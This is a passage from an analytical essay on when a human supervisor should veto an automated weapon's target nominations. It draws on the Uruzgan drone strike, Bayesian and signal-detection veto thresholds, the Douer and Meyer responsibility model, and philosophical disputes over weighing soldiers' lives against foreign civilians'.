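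But such a person should still count the absence of weapons as evidence against an attack. By Bayes' rule, if seeing a rifle makes an attack more likely, then a search that could have found a rifle and didn't must make it less likely, at least slightly. The crew treated visible weapons as a sign of hostility, but when they saw none, they took that as a sign that weapons were hidden. When an investigator asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to avoid the strike, he replied that it could have "travelled north."

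Poor video made it harder for everyone to identify what was on screen. The Predator was filming from about 14,000 feet, mostly in infrared, and even the screeners reported no women before the strike. But the poor video cannot explain why the crew doubted the children more than the rifles, since the picture was just as poor for both. Cowan drew the opposite conclusion from the same images, reasoning that any child the screeners could recognise at that resolution must be quite young.

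The command posts failed to correct a mistake they had not made. All three senior officers at Kandahar were asleep for most of the night, and an inexperienced captain only acknowledged the ground commander's reports. Even after the staff had decided on a search, they had no easy way to tell the commander. They would have had to type a message to the Predator crew, whose pilot would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to turn on his satellite phone. The day-shift captain said the staff would have stopped the strike if they had known about it. The commander insisted he had warned them between 8:20 and 8:30, but the records investigators could obtain ended before 7:00.

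Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the Special Forces task force at Bagram, also put direct pressure on the staff at Kandahar. After asking in his own operations centre whether anyone had dropped a bomb yet, he telephoned them and made it plain that he wanted a strike. He wrongly believed that the convoy was still approaching Khod. The staff chose a search anyway, and Gregory found that the ground commander knew nothing about their discussions, so the call does not seem to have caused the strike.

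### Same convoy, different judgements

Several people judged the convoy that morning, with different amounts of contact with the troops.

| Who | In danger if the convoy attacked? | Spoke directly with the ground team? | View of the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground commander at Khod | Yes | Was with them | About to complete a trap |
| Predator crew in Nevada | No | Yes, by radio | Hostile and perhaps outflanking the team |
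| Chief screener in Florida | No | No | Leaving the area |
| Military lawyer at Kandahar | No | No | No hostile act or intent |
| Colonel at Bagram | No | No | Closing in on Khod |

The most useful comparison is between the Predator crew and the chief screener, who were equally safe and watched the same video. The crew had spent hours talking to an anxious controller, while the screener had no radio link to him. They disagreed, as we would expect if danger to the troops influenced the crew through the radio. But their jobs also differed. The crew might get to fire a missile, and the screener was a contractor who said she had to be completely sure of every assessment, since a complaint from the Air Force would go to her employer.

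The other people in the table weaken the pattern. The colonel wanted a strike although he never spoke to the team. The staff at Kandahar knew that the team might face an attack, and some of them thought the convoy was probably hostile, but they still preferred a search. Knowing that troops are in danger is not enough to make everyone favour firing.

The ground commander matters most because he had the authority to approve the strike. He was miles from the vehicles and could not see them, so he too was a remote supervisor, but he believed they were coming to attack him. The Predator crew's safety did not remove self-threat from the decision, because the commander made it.

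He waited nearly four hours after the gunship found the convoy. At 5:31 he judged the convoy too far away and let the gunship leave without firing. He sent the jets away because he thought helicopter crews could identify people better. This behaviour does not fit a simple story in which a frightened man fires as soon as he can. The investigators praised his "tactical patience".

But according to the controller's radio messages, he was also waiting for the vehicles to come closer and bunch together and for the helicopters to get into place, so that he could destroy the whole convoy. Waiting can be a sign of a high criterion, but someone who has already decided to attack may also wait until he has the means.

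The commander also thought he had much less time than he did. He believed the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while an officer at Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes and the lieutenant commanding the helicopters estimated at least a couple of hours. Fear may have shortened the commander's estimate, but the intercepts or his poor information about the vehicles' location could also explain it. A calm commander who believed he had only 15 minutes might have fired too.

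The screener's missing message could have mattered even if he was calm. Suppose he was 80% sure the convoy was hostile and would fire only if he was more than 75% sure. Suppose also that a screener was four times as likely to conclude that a convoy was leaving if it was harmless as if it was hostile. Hearing her conclusion should have reduced his confidence to 50%, and he would have held his fire. The pilot had already told him, through the controller, that the convoy might be leaving, so her message might have lowered his confidence by less. But a crew can cause a wrongful engagement in this way, without firing or changing anyone's criterion, by passing on one kind of evidence more readily than another.

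Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues that the rules encouraged this selection. To justify a strike, the personnel needed evidence of weapons, men of fighting age and movement that looked tactical. Holder thinks they had already decided to strike and then looked for each of these without asking whether the passengers might be ordinary travellers. He does not claim they knew the passengers were civilians. The controller's early remark about getting enough evidence to attack supports Holder's reading. But the need for such evidence also helped delay the strike for hours. McHale concluded that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but violated the intent of McChrystal's order, so a stricter rule, properly applied, might have prevented it.

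### Orders that override doubt

The Predator crew at Uruzgan largely shared the commander's suspicion. By contrast, Claudia Hauer, who teaches ethics at the US Air Force Academy, describes a pilot who did not want to fire. The 23-year-old lieutenant had followed a man in Afghanistan for weeks from a console in Nevada. When the controller told him to prepare a strike, he warned that children were in view. The controller said he could see them too, but added, "when I tell you to shoot, you're gonna shoot."

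Hauer interviewed the pilots herself but withheld their names and reconstructed the quotations, so the exact words are uncertain. She does not say whether the lieutenant fired. She also does not mention any troops in danger, so the case is evidence more about authority than about force protection. The lieutenant seems to have objected to the risk to the children rather than doubted that the man was the right target.

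Another pilot's story comes closer to a wrongful engagement. A ground commander, angry about a recent attack on American troops, was watching a drone's video on a laptop and ordered the pilot to fire at some figures. They turned out to be men and children digging an irrigation ditch. The attack influenced this decision through the commander's anger rather than the pilot's fear.

Orders like these can increase wrongful engagements without changing the operator's own criterion. Suppose a pilot would fire at 16 of every 100 harmless people she sees, and her commander would fire at 31. If both have to agree, the weapon fires at no more than 16, and at about 5 if their mistakes are independent. If he can overrule her, it fires at 31, however careful she is. Someone who counted only the shots would wrongly conclude that she was too ready to fire.

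Some orders can be refused or delayed. The British Reaper pilot who thought an armed man was a farmer refused to fire, and Lt Clifton's doubts made controllers wait. A supervisor's restraint therefore protects the people on her screen only if she is willing to refuse and her refusal stops the weapon from firing.

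## The veto criterion that unequal costs imply

A supervisor can be safe, calm and free to refuse a shot, and still let almost every shot go ahead. Whether she is right to do so depends on how bad each error is, how common threats are, how accurate the machine is and how much she can see for herself. The earlier rule for a lone observer covers all of these except the machine's accuracy.

### From two costs to a rule

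Take the pickup truck approaching the patrol again. A lone observer should hold fire when the odds of a threat are below W/M, the loss from a wrongful engagement divided by the loss from a missed threat. Let P be the probability that the truck is a threat once the supervisor has taken everything into account, including the nomination. She should veto when P/(1 − P) is below W/M, which rearranges to:

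veto if P < W / (W + M)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. When a missed threat is ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9%, so she should let the drone fire at many trucks that are probably harmless. When a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold rises to about 91%. Similarly, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) hold in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that people in the fog of war may act once the evidence reaches a certain threshold and inaction seems riskier than action, and that the threshold should rise with the humanitarian risk.

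To arrive at P, the supervisor has to combine the nomination with what she sees. Let p be the share of objects that are threats, h the share of threats that the machine nominates (its hit rate) and f the share of harmless objects that it nominates (its false-alarm rate). From here on, q is the probability of a threat after the nomination but before she has looked for herself. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

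q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × [h / f]

Her own evidence then multiplies these odds by L, its likelihood ratio. She should veto when the result is below W/M, so the rule becomes:

veto if L < [W / M] × [(1 − q) / q]

This is the lone observer's rule with q in place of p. A nomination from a useful machine makes q higher than p, so the supervisor needs less evidence of her own to allow the shot.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, derive a more general form of the same rule for the operator of an autonomous weapon, which also assigns values to correct decisions. Their operator has another criterion for objects that the machine did not select, because he can order an attack on those too. A supervisor who has only a veto cannot order an attack on a threat that the machine missed.

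### A thousand objects on a road

Suppose 1,000 objects come down the road and 100 of them are threats. The machine nominates 95% of the threats and 5% of the harmless objects, or 95 threats and 45 harmless objects. So q is 95/140, or about 68%. Although the machine classifies 95% of all objects correctly, nearly a third of its nominations are wrong, because harmless objects are nine times as common as threats.

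Suppose the supervisor's d′ is 1.5 and her evidence follows the usual two bell curves of equal width, centered at −0.75 for harmless objects and +0.75 for threats. The machine's d′ is about 3.3, so it tells threats from harmless objects much better than she does. If the two errors are equally bad, she should veto when L is below 45/95, or about 0.47, which puts her cutoff at ln(0.47)/1.5, or about −0.5. She then vetoes about 60% of the harmless objects the machine nominates and about 11% of the threats.

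The table gives the average results for an ideal supervisor, who follows the rule exactly, at three cost ratios.

| Per 1,000 objects | Errors equally bad | Missed threat ten times as bad | Wrongful engagement ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful nominations vetoed, out of 45 | 27 (60%) | 4.5 (10%) | 43 (96%) |
| Real threats vetoed, out of 95 | 10 (11%) | 0.3 (0.3%) | 58 (61%) |
| Harmless objects fired on | 18 | 40.5 | 1.7 |
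| Threats engaged | 85 | 94.7 | 37 |

When a missed threat is ten times as bad as firing on a harmless object, the supervisor vetoes only about five of the 140 nominations, and the drone fires on nine out of ten harmless objects the machine nominates. She sees as well as before and has nothing to fear, so the costs alone explain why she vetoes so few.

This matters for premise 3, that nothing else in her position has the same effect as self-threat. An auditor who counted her vetoes could not tell her apart from a frightened supervisor, or from one who had stopped paying attention, without knowing what costs she was applying and how well she could see.

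When a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed threat, she vetoes most nominations, stopping nearly all the wrongful shots but also 58 of the 95 justified ones. If her screen went blank, she would have no evidence either way, so L would be 1. She should then veto every nomination if a wrongful engagement is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a missed threat, and none otherwise.

### The costs already in the machine

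The machine also has a criterion, which is zero because a detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has no bias toward either response. On a road where harmless objects are nine times as common as threats, a criterion of zero is best for a detector working alone only if a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongful engagement. The designers may have wanted this ratio, or they may have tuned the software on test data in which half the objects were threats.

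The number of nominations a supervisor vetoes depends partly on how well the machine's setting matches the weight she gives each error. The setting already suits a supervisor who considers a missed threat ten times as bad as a wrongful nomination, and she finds little to veto. One who considers the two errors equally bad vetoes 27 wrongful nominations.

Changing the software could correct that mismatch more effectively. Suppose again that the errors are equally bad. The machine alone makes 50 errors per 1,000 objects, of which 45 are wrongful engagements and five are missed threats. The ideal supervisor would reduce the total to 33. Raising the machine's criterion to its best value and removing the supervisor would instead reduce it to about 26, with nine wrongful engagements and 16 missed threats.

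She could still improve the retuned machine's performance, but probably not by much. Meyer (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found that a person working with a machine that gives yes-or-no answers often does little better than the better of the two could alone. His approximation gives this pair a joint d′ of at most about 3.4, compared with 3.3 for the machine alone.

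These calculations assume the machine performs as well on the road as it did in testing. A supervisor is more useful if the machine performs worse on the road, or if she can see something it cannot.

### Watching the same video

The rule multiplies the odds from the nomination by the supervisor's own likelihood ratio, which is valid only if her errors are unrelated to the machine's. Douer and Meyer state this assumption and give the example of a person and a machine that judge a target by different properties, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature.

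A supervisor who watches the machine's own video has no independent view. If a load of melons under a tarpaulin looks like a bomb on the infrared camera, both the supervisor and the machine may mistake it for one. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may not make out a coloured marking, such as the red crescent on a hospital. A supervisor watching the same picture would not see it either.

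Even a partial overlap between her errors and the machine's can make her veto much less effective. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the two kinds of error are equally bad and she keeps the cutoff from the example, she vetoes only about 19% of the wrongful nominations instead of 60%, and the drone fires on about 36 harmless objects per 1,000 instead of 18. She vetoes fewer because the harmless objects that reach her are the ones that fooled the machine, and those tend to look like threats to her too.

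Knowing about the overlap would not make the supervisor as useful as before. Her view now adds less new information, and a nominated object is still more likely than not to be a threat, so an ideal supervisor who weighed both errors equally would veto even fewer nominations.

People often overlook this kind of overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the statistical dependence between those predictions and their own information. A supervisor who neglects this dependence treats the nomination and her own impression as independent evidence, when they partly rest on the same information.

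A second sensor, a map of hospitals or a call to someone in the village would give her independent information. Another possibility is to hide the machine's answer from her. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours having a person and a machine judge separately, with a second person breaking ties. But its formula also assumes that their errors are independent, and hiding the answer does not ensure this if everyone watches the same video.

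The tie-breaker can also reduce accuracy when the machine is much better than the people. With a d′ of 1.5, an unbiased person is right about 77% of the time. Two such people and a machine that is right 95% of the time would be right about 93% of the time together, so the machine would do better alone. Finding a second person would also take time that a supervisor with an eight-second countdown does not have.

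### Guessed odds and soldiers who can shoot

Nobody is likely to know exactly what share of the trucks on a road are threats. Suppose the supervisor believes it is 10% but it is really 2%. Out of every 1,000 objects, the machine then nominates 19 threats and 49 harmless ones. If she minds both errors equally and applies the rule with the wrong figure, the drone fires on about 20 of the harmless objects. If she used the right figure, with the same eyesight and still minding both errors equally, it would fire on about four, but she would veto about nine real threats instead of two.

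Misjudging the machine's error rate has a similar effect. If its false-alarm rate on this road is 10% instead of 5%, the chance that a nominated target is a threat is 51%, not 68%.

Devitt and colleagues report on an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents, which found that the vast majority came from human error, such as the misidentifications described earlier, and not from a judgement that the military gain outweighed the harm. A wrong belief about how common threats are or a poor picture of the scene could contribute to such mistakes. Changing how much a supervisor minds a wrongful engagement might have prevented some of them, but it would not have corrected the belief or the picture.

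To apply the rule, she also needs a realistic estimate of what follows a veto. The soldiers beside the broken-down vehicle are armed, so a real attacker she spares may not reach them. Suppose a successful attack would be ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement, but the soldiers would stop eight out of ten attackers without loss. On average, vetoing a real threat is then only twice as bad as a wrongful engagement. If 10% of nominations are real threats, as in the original example, she should set a criterion that leads her to veto about 42% of wrongful nominations instead of 10%, and about 4% of real threats.

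But the soldiers might also shoot the farmer she has spared. If they would shoot eight out of ten such farmers, her veto saves fewer lives, the ratio returns to ten to one, and she should again veto only 10% of wrongful nominations. If she leaves the decision to them, they may get close enough to see the melons, but they face the danger to themselves that she has escaped.

A veto may also just postpone the decision. If the truck is still twenty minutes away and the drone can nominate it again, vetoing the first nomination does very little harm and leaves time for a better look.

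### When silence lets the machine fire

In Douer and Meyer's model, it makes no difference whether the weapon fires only if the operator approves or fires unless the operator vetoes. The operator has the same information and makes the same choice either way. Douer and Meyer note that this holds only because the model ignores time.

If a supervisor runs out of time before choosing, the default takes effect. This could happen even if she is calm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, lists short presentation times and poor interfaces among the things that keep people from noticing problems.

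Suppose she freezes or runs out of time on one nomination in five, at random, and minds both errors equally.

| Per 1,000 objects | Harmless objects fired on | Nominated threats not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| She always decides in time | 18 | 10 |
| Silence lets the machine fire | 23 | 8 |
| Silence stops the machine | 14 | 27 |

The probability threshold also applies when she does not respond. The only evidence is then the nomination, which gives a 68% chance of a threat, so letting silence mean "fire" is the better default only if a wrongful engagement is less than about 2.1 times as bad as a missed threat. But she may not freeze at random. If she hesitates mostly when something about a truck doesn't fit an attacker, more of the undecided cases will be farmers, which strengthens the argument for holding fire.

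The default can matter even when she decides in time, because acting may be unpleasant. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a threshold for human override. In a simple case, the threshold depends only on the ratio of two switching costs, one of which is the mental effort of taking over, and it is 0.5 when the two are equal.

A weapons supervisor who vetoes a shot might also have to justify herself to an angry commander. If she dreads having to act a fifth as much as she dreads either error, she will stop about 49% of wrongful nominations when shots go ahead unless she vetoes them, and about 70% when shots need her approval.

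The default is also a reason simulator results may not carry over to a veto. A participant who froze in front of a harmless man was correct by accident, because freezing meant not shooting. If a supervisor with a veto freezes over a harmless truck, the wrongful engagement goes ahead.

Freezing could easily have as large an effect as the shift in criterion that the simulators suggest. In the earlier illustration based on the police officers and the cannon, the threat of being shot lowered the officers' criterion by about 0.13. The same shift in this supervisor would lead the drone to fire on about two more harmless objects per 1,000, and so would freezing on one nomination in twelve.

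But people who show bodily signs of freezing can still respond, since the Dutch police recruits whose hearts slowed under threat fired faster.

### How much of the outcome is hers

Supervisors who rarely veto raise the question of how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer, who are engineers at Tel Aviv University, built their model to measure this. They look at how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once we know what the machine decided, and attribute that remainder to the person:

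responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon fires, and Y is the machine's classification. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon fires, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains when we know Y. If a supervisor lets every nomination through, the nominations completely predict the shots, and her responsibility is zero. If the shots are unrelated to the machine's classifications, her responsibility is 100%.

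For the supervisor in the example, the formula gives about 24% when both errors are equally bad, 50% when a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad, and 5% when a missed threat is ten times as bad. In the last case, the machine determines nearly every outcome even though she is doing her job perfectly.

In their weapon example, Douer and Meyer assumed that one object in five was a target and that the operator and the machine had the same preferences. The operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the machine's d′ was more than twice his, and was close to zero when it was more than three times his. When the two were equally sensitive, his responsibility was about 60 to 80% if both were poor at telling targets from non-targets and 40 to 60% if both were good at it. He relied more on himself when his criterion differed greatly from the machine's. When the machine was three times as sensitive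 as he was, a more than tenfold difference in criterion raised his responsibility from under 10% to between 40 and 50%.

They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence, and may expose operators to blame for outcomes they hardly affected.

Their measure is useful for detecting a supervisor who has no influence, but a high score doesn't mean that she uses her influence well. If she decided each nomination in the example by coin toss, her responsibility would be about 38%, higher than the 24% of the ideal supervisor who considers both errors equally bad.

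*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for judging a single past decision. One compares the probabilities a person should have held with those supported by the machine's information alone and by her own information alone. It is zero if her information did not change the probabilities and one if the machine's did not.

The other measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew and the possible losses. It converts the gap between the expected values of her action and the best available one into a number that is 1 for the best action and close to 0 for a much worse one. Suppose the supervisor's own view of a nominated truck has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, so that the chance of a threat is about 39%. If each error loses one unit, vetoing has an expected loss of 0.39 and letting the drone fire has one of 0.61.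 Letting it fire then scores about 0.80. If each error loses ten units, the same decision scores about 0.11. An inquiry using this measure would therefore have to agree on the scale of the losses before it could judge anyone unreasonable.

### Students who overruled a better machine

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their model by having 60 students act as factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles on a screen and had to reject those that represented defective items, which tended to be longer. A coloured square showed a machine's classification of the item, red for defective and green for intact. Four items in ten were defective. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

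The researchers set each student's d′ at either 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the two ranges of lengths overlapped. Every student did 100 trials with each of two machines, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2.3. The first 50 trials with each machine were for learning.

| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Responsibility of an ideal user | Average responsibility measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
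| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted behaviour fairly well except when weak inspectors had a good machine. Those inspectors relied on themselves far too much, and their joint d′ was 2.0, lower than the 2.3 they would have achieved by following the coloured square.

In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two machines that both had a d′ of 2.3. One had a suitable criterion, and the other flagged items as defective far too easily. The second machine caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones, much like a weapon designed mainly to avoid missing threats. With both machines, the students took on more responsibility than an ideal user would have. Their responsibility was 85% instead of 73% with the second machine, and 43% instead of 12% with the first.

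Across the six groups, the correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98. This is strong evidence that the model ranks these situations correctly, but it is based on only six averages and is compatible with the large gaps for weak inspectors.

The students' cutoffs after a red square determined how often they would overrule the machine. With the suitable machine in the second experiment, they vetoed too often: their average cutoff was −1, while the ideal was −1.95. At a cutoff of −1, a student would overrule about 31% of false alarms and 7% of correct alarms, whereas an ideal user would overrule about 7% and 1%. With the machine that flagged too much, their cutoff was −0.1, quite close to the ideal of −0.4.

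Other research finds that people make poor use of good decision aids. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied people with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and note that operators often do worse than they would if they combined their own judgment with the aid's in the statistically ideal way. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

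Professionals overrule machines too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot, but only 84% of the time when it found one. The 16% rejection rate does not show whether they overruled it too often, since some of its findings were presumably wrong.

If supervisors behaved like the students, they would spare more harmless people than the rule requires and also miss more threats. But the students had up to 30 seconds with each rectangle and learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also had to click a button for either answer, so doing nothing never counted as a choice. A supervisor with a veto has seconds to decide and may never find out whether the target was harmless.

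## Whose losses should set the costs

The veto rule works with any values of W, the loss from a wrongful engagement, and M, the loss from a missed threat, but it doesn't specify whose losses to count. If the supervisor lets the drone kill a farmer, she may feel guilty or lose her job, her air force may face public anger, and the farmer loses his life. If she vetoes a shot at a real bomber, she and the air force again bear losses of their own, and soldiers may die.

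The same decision therefore has three cost ratios. The *personal ratio* compares the blame and guilt she can expect from each error. The *institutional ratio* compares what her force would lose from each error in personnel, money and political support. The *justified ratio* is the one that law and morality require her to use.

Suppose a missed threat would bring her four times as much blame and guilt as a wrongful engagement and do her air force twice as much damage, but the two errors are equally bad morally. By the threshold formula, she should veto when the chance of a threat is below 20% to protect herself, below 33% to protect the air force, and below 50% to do the right thing. If the truck has a 40% chance of being a threat, she should veto only under the justified ratio, which weighs the two errors equally. If she used either of the other ratios, she would wrongly let the drone fire,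 even if she were unafraid and calculated correctly.

### Who finds out about each error

An army soon learns when one of its soldiers dies, but may never learn that a man it killed was a farmer. Investigators therefore probably have a better chance of examining missed threats than wrongful engagements.

The evidence for this mostly concerns civilian casualties. CNA's report on drone strikes in Pakistan concluded that the US government underestimated civilian casualties there, partly because it checked too little on the ground. Just Security's review of the report replied that outsiders could not know how officials checked the strikes, because the program was covert. The report also relied on a 2012 newspaper story, which the White House eventually disavowed, that the administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. If officials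 had followed that practice, most wrongful strikes on men would have disappeared from their records.

Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, writes that the US military has admitted to its biggest civilian harm incidents in years but has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. According to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, the Pentagon cut the staff who prevent and investigate civilian casualties by about 90% within months of Pete Hegseth becoming defense secretary in early 2025.

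None of these sources measures how often investigations of friendly deaths fail, so the gap between those investigations and investigations of civilian deaths is an inference. Civilian deaths can also lead to a thorough inquiry, as those in the Uruzgan strike did.

Even so, a difference in how often the two errors are discovered could by itself greatly change the personal ratio. Suppose the supervisor would be blamed equally for either error if it were discovered, but her commanders discover every missed threat and only three in ten wrongful engagements. Her expected blame for a wrongful engagement is then 0.3 times that for a missed threat, and her threshold for firing falls from 50% to 23%. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects on a road, the drone would fire on about 32 harmless ones instead of 18.

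The supervisor's guilt also depends on whether she finds out what happened. A drone crew that stays overhead may see relatives collecting the bodies, but a supervisor who has moved on to the next nomination may never know that she has anything to feel guilty about.

A veto may make the difference larger. If she lets a wrongful shot through, she can point to the software that nominated the target, whereas if she stops a shot at a real attacker, she is on record as having overruled a machine that was right. However, Douer and Meyer worried that people would be blamed for outcomes they hardly influenced, and in that case she would be blamed heavily for the wrongful shot as well.

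Discovery also does not always lead to punishment. American investigators found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown, whereas after Uruzgan, McHale recommended disciplining six officers. The Tornado's crew were friendly airmen killed by a mistaken shot, so careful investigation of friendly deaths does not always encourage operators to fire. An air-defence operator has good reason to expect an inquiry if she mistakenly shoots down an ally, and more reason than a supervisor who mistakenly kills a farmer.

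### What the force itself loses

When a soldier dies, the force loses a trained person and some public support for the war. When it kills a civilian, it may lose the population's goodwill and make a payment to the family, and the enemy may gain recruits. The payments are small. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) cites 71 that the US military made in Afghanistan and Iraq in 2019, ranging from $131 to $35,000.

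Political consequences probably matter more, and they depend on publicity. President Obama said that criticism from groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, even when he thought it unfair, probably kept officials careful about using lethal force. In 2026, after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed almost 170 people, most of them children, the Pentagon considered restoring up to half of the civilian-protection posts it had cut. The pupils' lives mattered just as much before the strike, but their deaths made killing civilians more politically damaging for the Pentagon.

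That cost may not stay high. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort.

Commanders can also try to change the ratio from within the military. In Afghanistan, McChrystal introduced an award for "courageous restraint". Raman and colleagues, citing earlier research, say the initiative soon failed because it saved civilians but increased American casualties.

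Some institutional losses arguably should not count in the justified ratio. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011), the legal philosopher David Luban considers the claim that soldiers' lives should count for more because soldiers are also military assets. He objects that this counts soldiers twice, as human beings and as military assets, while counting everyone else once. He also denies that an army may treat low casualties as a military necessity on the grounds that voters at home will not tolerate high ones.

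### The dispute over soldiers and foreign civilians

The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin wrote a doctrine in 2005 for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. It ranks the people whose deaths an army should avoid. The state's soldiers rank below its own civilians and below foreigners in territory it effectively controls, but above foreign civilians in territory it does not control.

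Kasher and Yadlin's main reason is that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they argue that a democracy must be able to give a soldier a compelling justification for the risk it is sending him to face. They also hold that responsibility for the deaths of terrorists' neighbours falls first on the terrorists who fight from among them. They ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who chose not to leave.

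In 2009, the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argued that an army should take the same care around enemy noncombatants as it would around its own citizens, as *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) recounts. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had captured an Israeli kibbutz. The people trapped inside are Israelis in the first version, American Jews who support Israel in the second, American Jews who oppose its policies in the third, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields in the fourth. Margalit and Walzer thought that Israeli soldiers retaking the kibbutz should accept the same risks in all four cases.

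Kasher and Yadlin protested in The New York Review of Books that they had never simply put the safety of "our" soldiers before that of "their" civilians. They said the deciding factor was control of the territory, and the kibbutz was in Israel. They agreed that soldiers should accept costs to reduce civilian harm, and pointed to more than 150,000 warning phone calls during Israel's 2008–09 Gaza operation. But they did not think "cost" had to mean danger to the soldiers.

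Margalit and Walzer replied that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. Some people stay behind after warnings because they are old or sick, or are caring for someone who is. Finding out whether anyone has stayed usually puts soldiers at risk. In a later exchange, Margalit and Walzer said they were not asking a state to treat foreigners like citizens in every respect. For example, the United States need not provide health care for Afghans.

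Kasher and Yadlin's protest is a fair correction, but it makes little difference to a remote supervisor, because drones mostly fire into territory that their owners do not control, and that is where the doctrine puts soldiers first. According to Walzer (2016), the extra risk that the doctrine lets anyone demand of soldiers there is "zero".

Luban probably gives the best argument for Margalit and Walzer's side. He argues that an army has a special duty to protect its own people from enemy violence, but anyone who uses violence has a duty to protect innocent people from it. Similarly, a driver abroad has no right to take less care because the pedestrians are foreigners. Luban allows that soldiers may heroically choose to risk more for their own civilians, as long as they give foreign civilians the minimum care they owe to both.

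### From lives to ratios

To compare tactics, Luban uses a *risk transfer ratio*, the extra risk a tactic imposes on civilians divided by the risk it spares soldiers. His example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who shouted a warning before throwing grenades into French cellars. Luban supposes that a warning gives Richards a 50% chance of injury if Germans are inside, and that without one, any civilians inside are certain to be hurt. If Germans occupy one cellar in ten and civilians the rest, warning adds a 5% risk of injury for Richards at each cellar, and Luban puts the ratio for throwing without warning at 20 to 1. Averaged over all the cellars, the ratio is 18 to 1, because only nine in ten hold civilians.

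The same reasoning gives a cost ratio for the truck. Suppose it carries either one farmer or a bomb that would kill four soldiers. The threshold then depends on how much a farmer's life counts compared with a soldier's.

| How much one farmer counts | W/M | Veto if the chance of a threat is below |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much as a soldier | 1/16 | 6% |
| As much as a soldier | 1/4 | 20% |
| Twice as much as a soldier | 1/2 | 33% |

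Kasher and Yadlin rank the farmer below a soldier if the farmer lives outside the state's control, and above a soldier if the farmer is a citizen. Their ranking contains no numbers. Treating it as an absolute priority would bring the threshold close to zero, but they also require soldiers to minimise harm to civilians and keep it proportionate.

Margalit and Walzer's rule requires only that the ratio be the same for farmers at home and abroad. They admit they cannot say exactly how much risk soldiers must take. Luban calls equal weight the simplest form of treating lives as equal, but he thinks soldiers' professional honour requires them to accept more than one unit of risk to spare civilians one unit of risk from the soldiers' own violence. On this view, the farmer counts for more than a soldier, as in the bottom row.

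These writers mostly had in mind bystanders near a real enemy. The farmer in the truck is a mistaken target, so applying their views to him extends them to a different kind of case. Kasher and Yadlin require convincing evidence before an army treats someone as a terrorist, though they accept evidence that is only probable.

Their doctrine also has a rule for uncertain intelligence that works much like the veto rule. The severity of a threat determines how probable it must be before the army treats it as certain. But when probabilities are low or unknown, commanders are supposed to compare only the worst outcomes. If four dead soldiers are worse than one dead farmer, that comparison favours firing on the truck even when it is very unlikely to carry a bomb.

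### Does her own safety change the justified ratio?

Moving the supervisor out of danger removes her own death from M but not the patrol's deaths. Suppose she is one of five soldiers beside the vehicle and counts her own life double. A successful attack would then be a loss of 6 units and a farmer's death a loss of 1, so her threshold would be 1/7, or about 14%. If she instead watches five other soldiers from a console and counts their lives equally, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, so her own safety hardly changes it.

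The choice of whose losses to count matters much more when nobody on the supervisor's side is near the target. Kasher and Yadlin's argument is about what a state may ask of soldiers in danger. If a mistake would endanger no soldier, their ranking of whose safety comes first gives her no reason to favour firing, although she may still have to consider civilians whom a real attacker could kill later.

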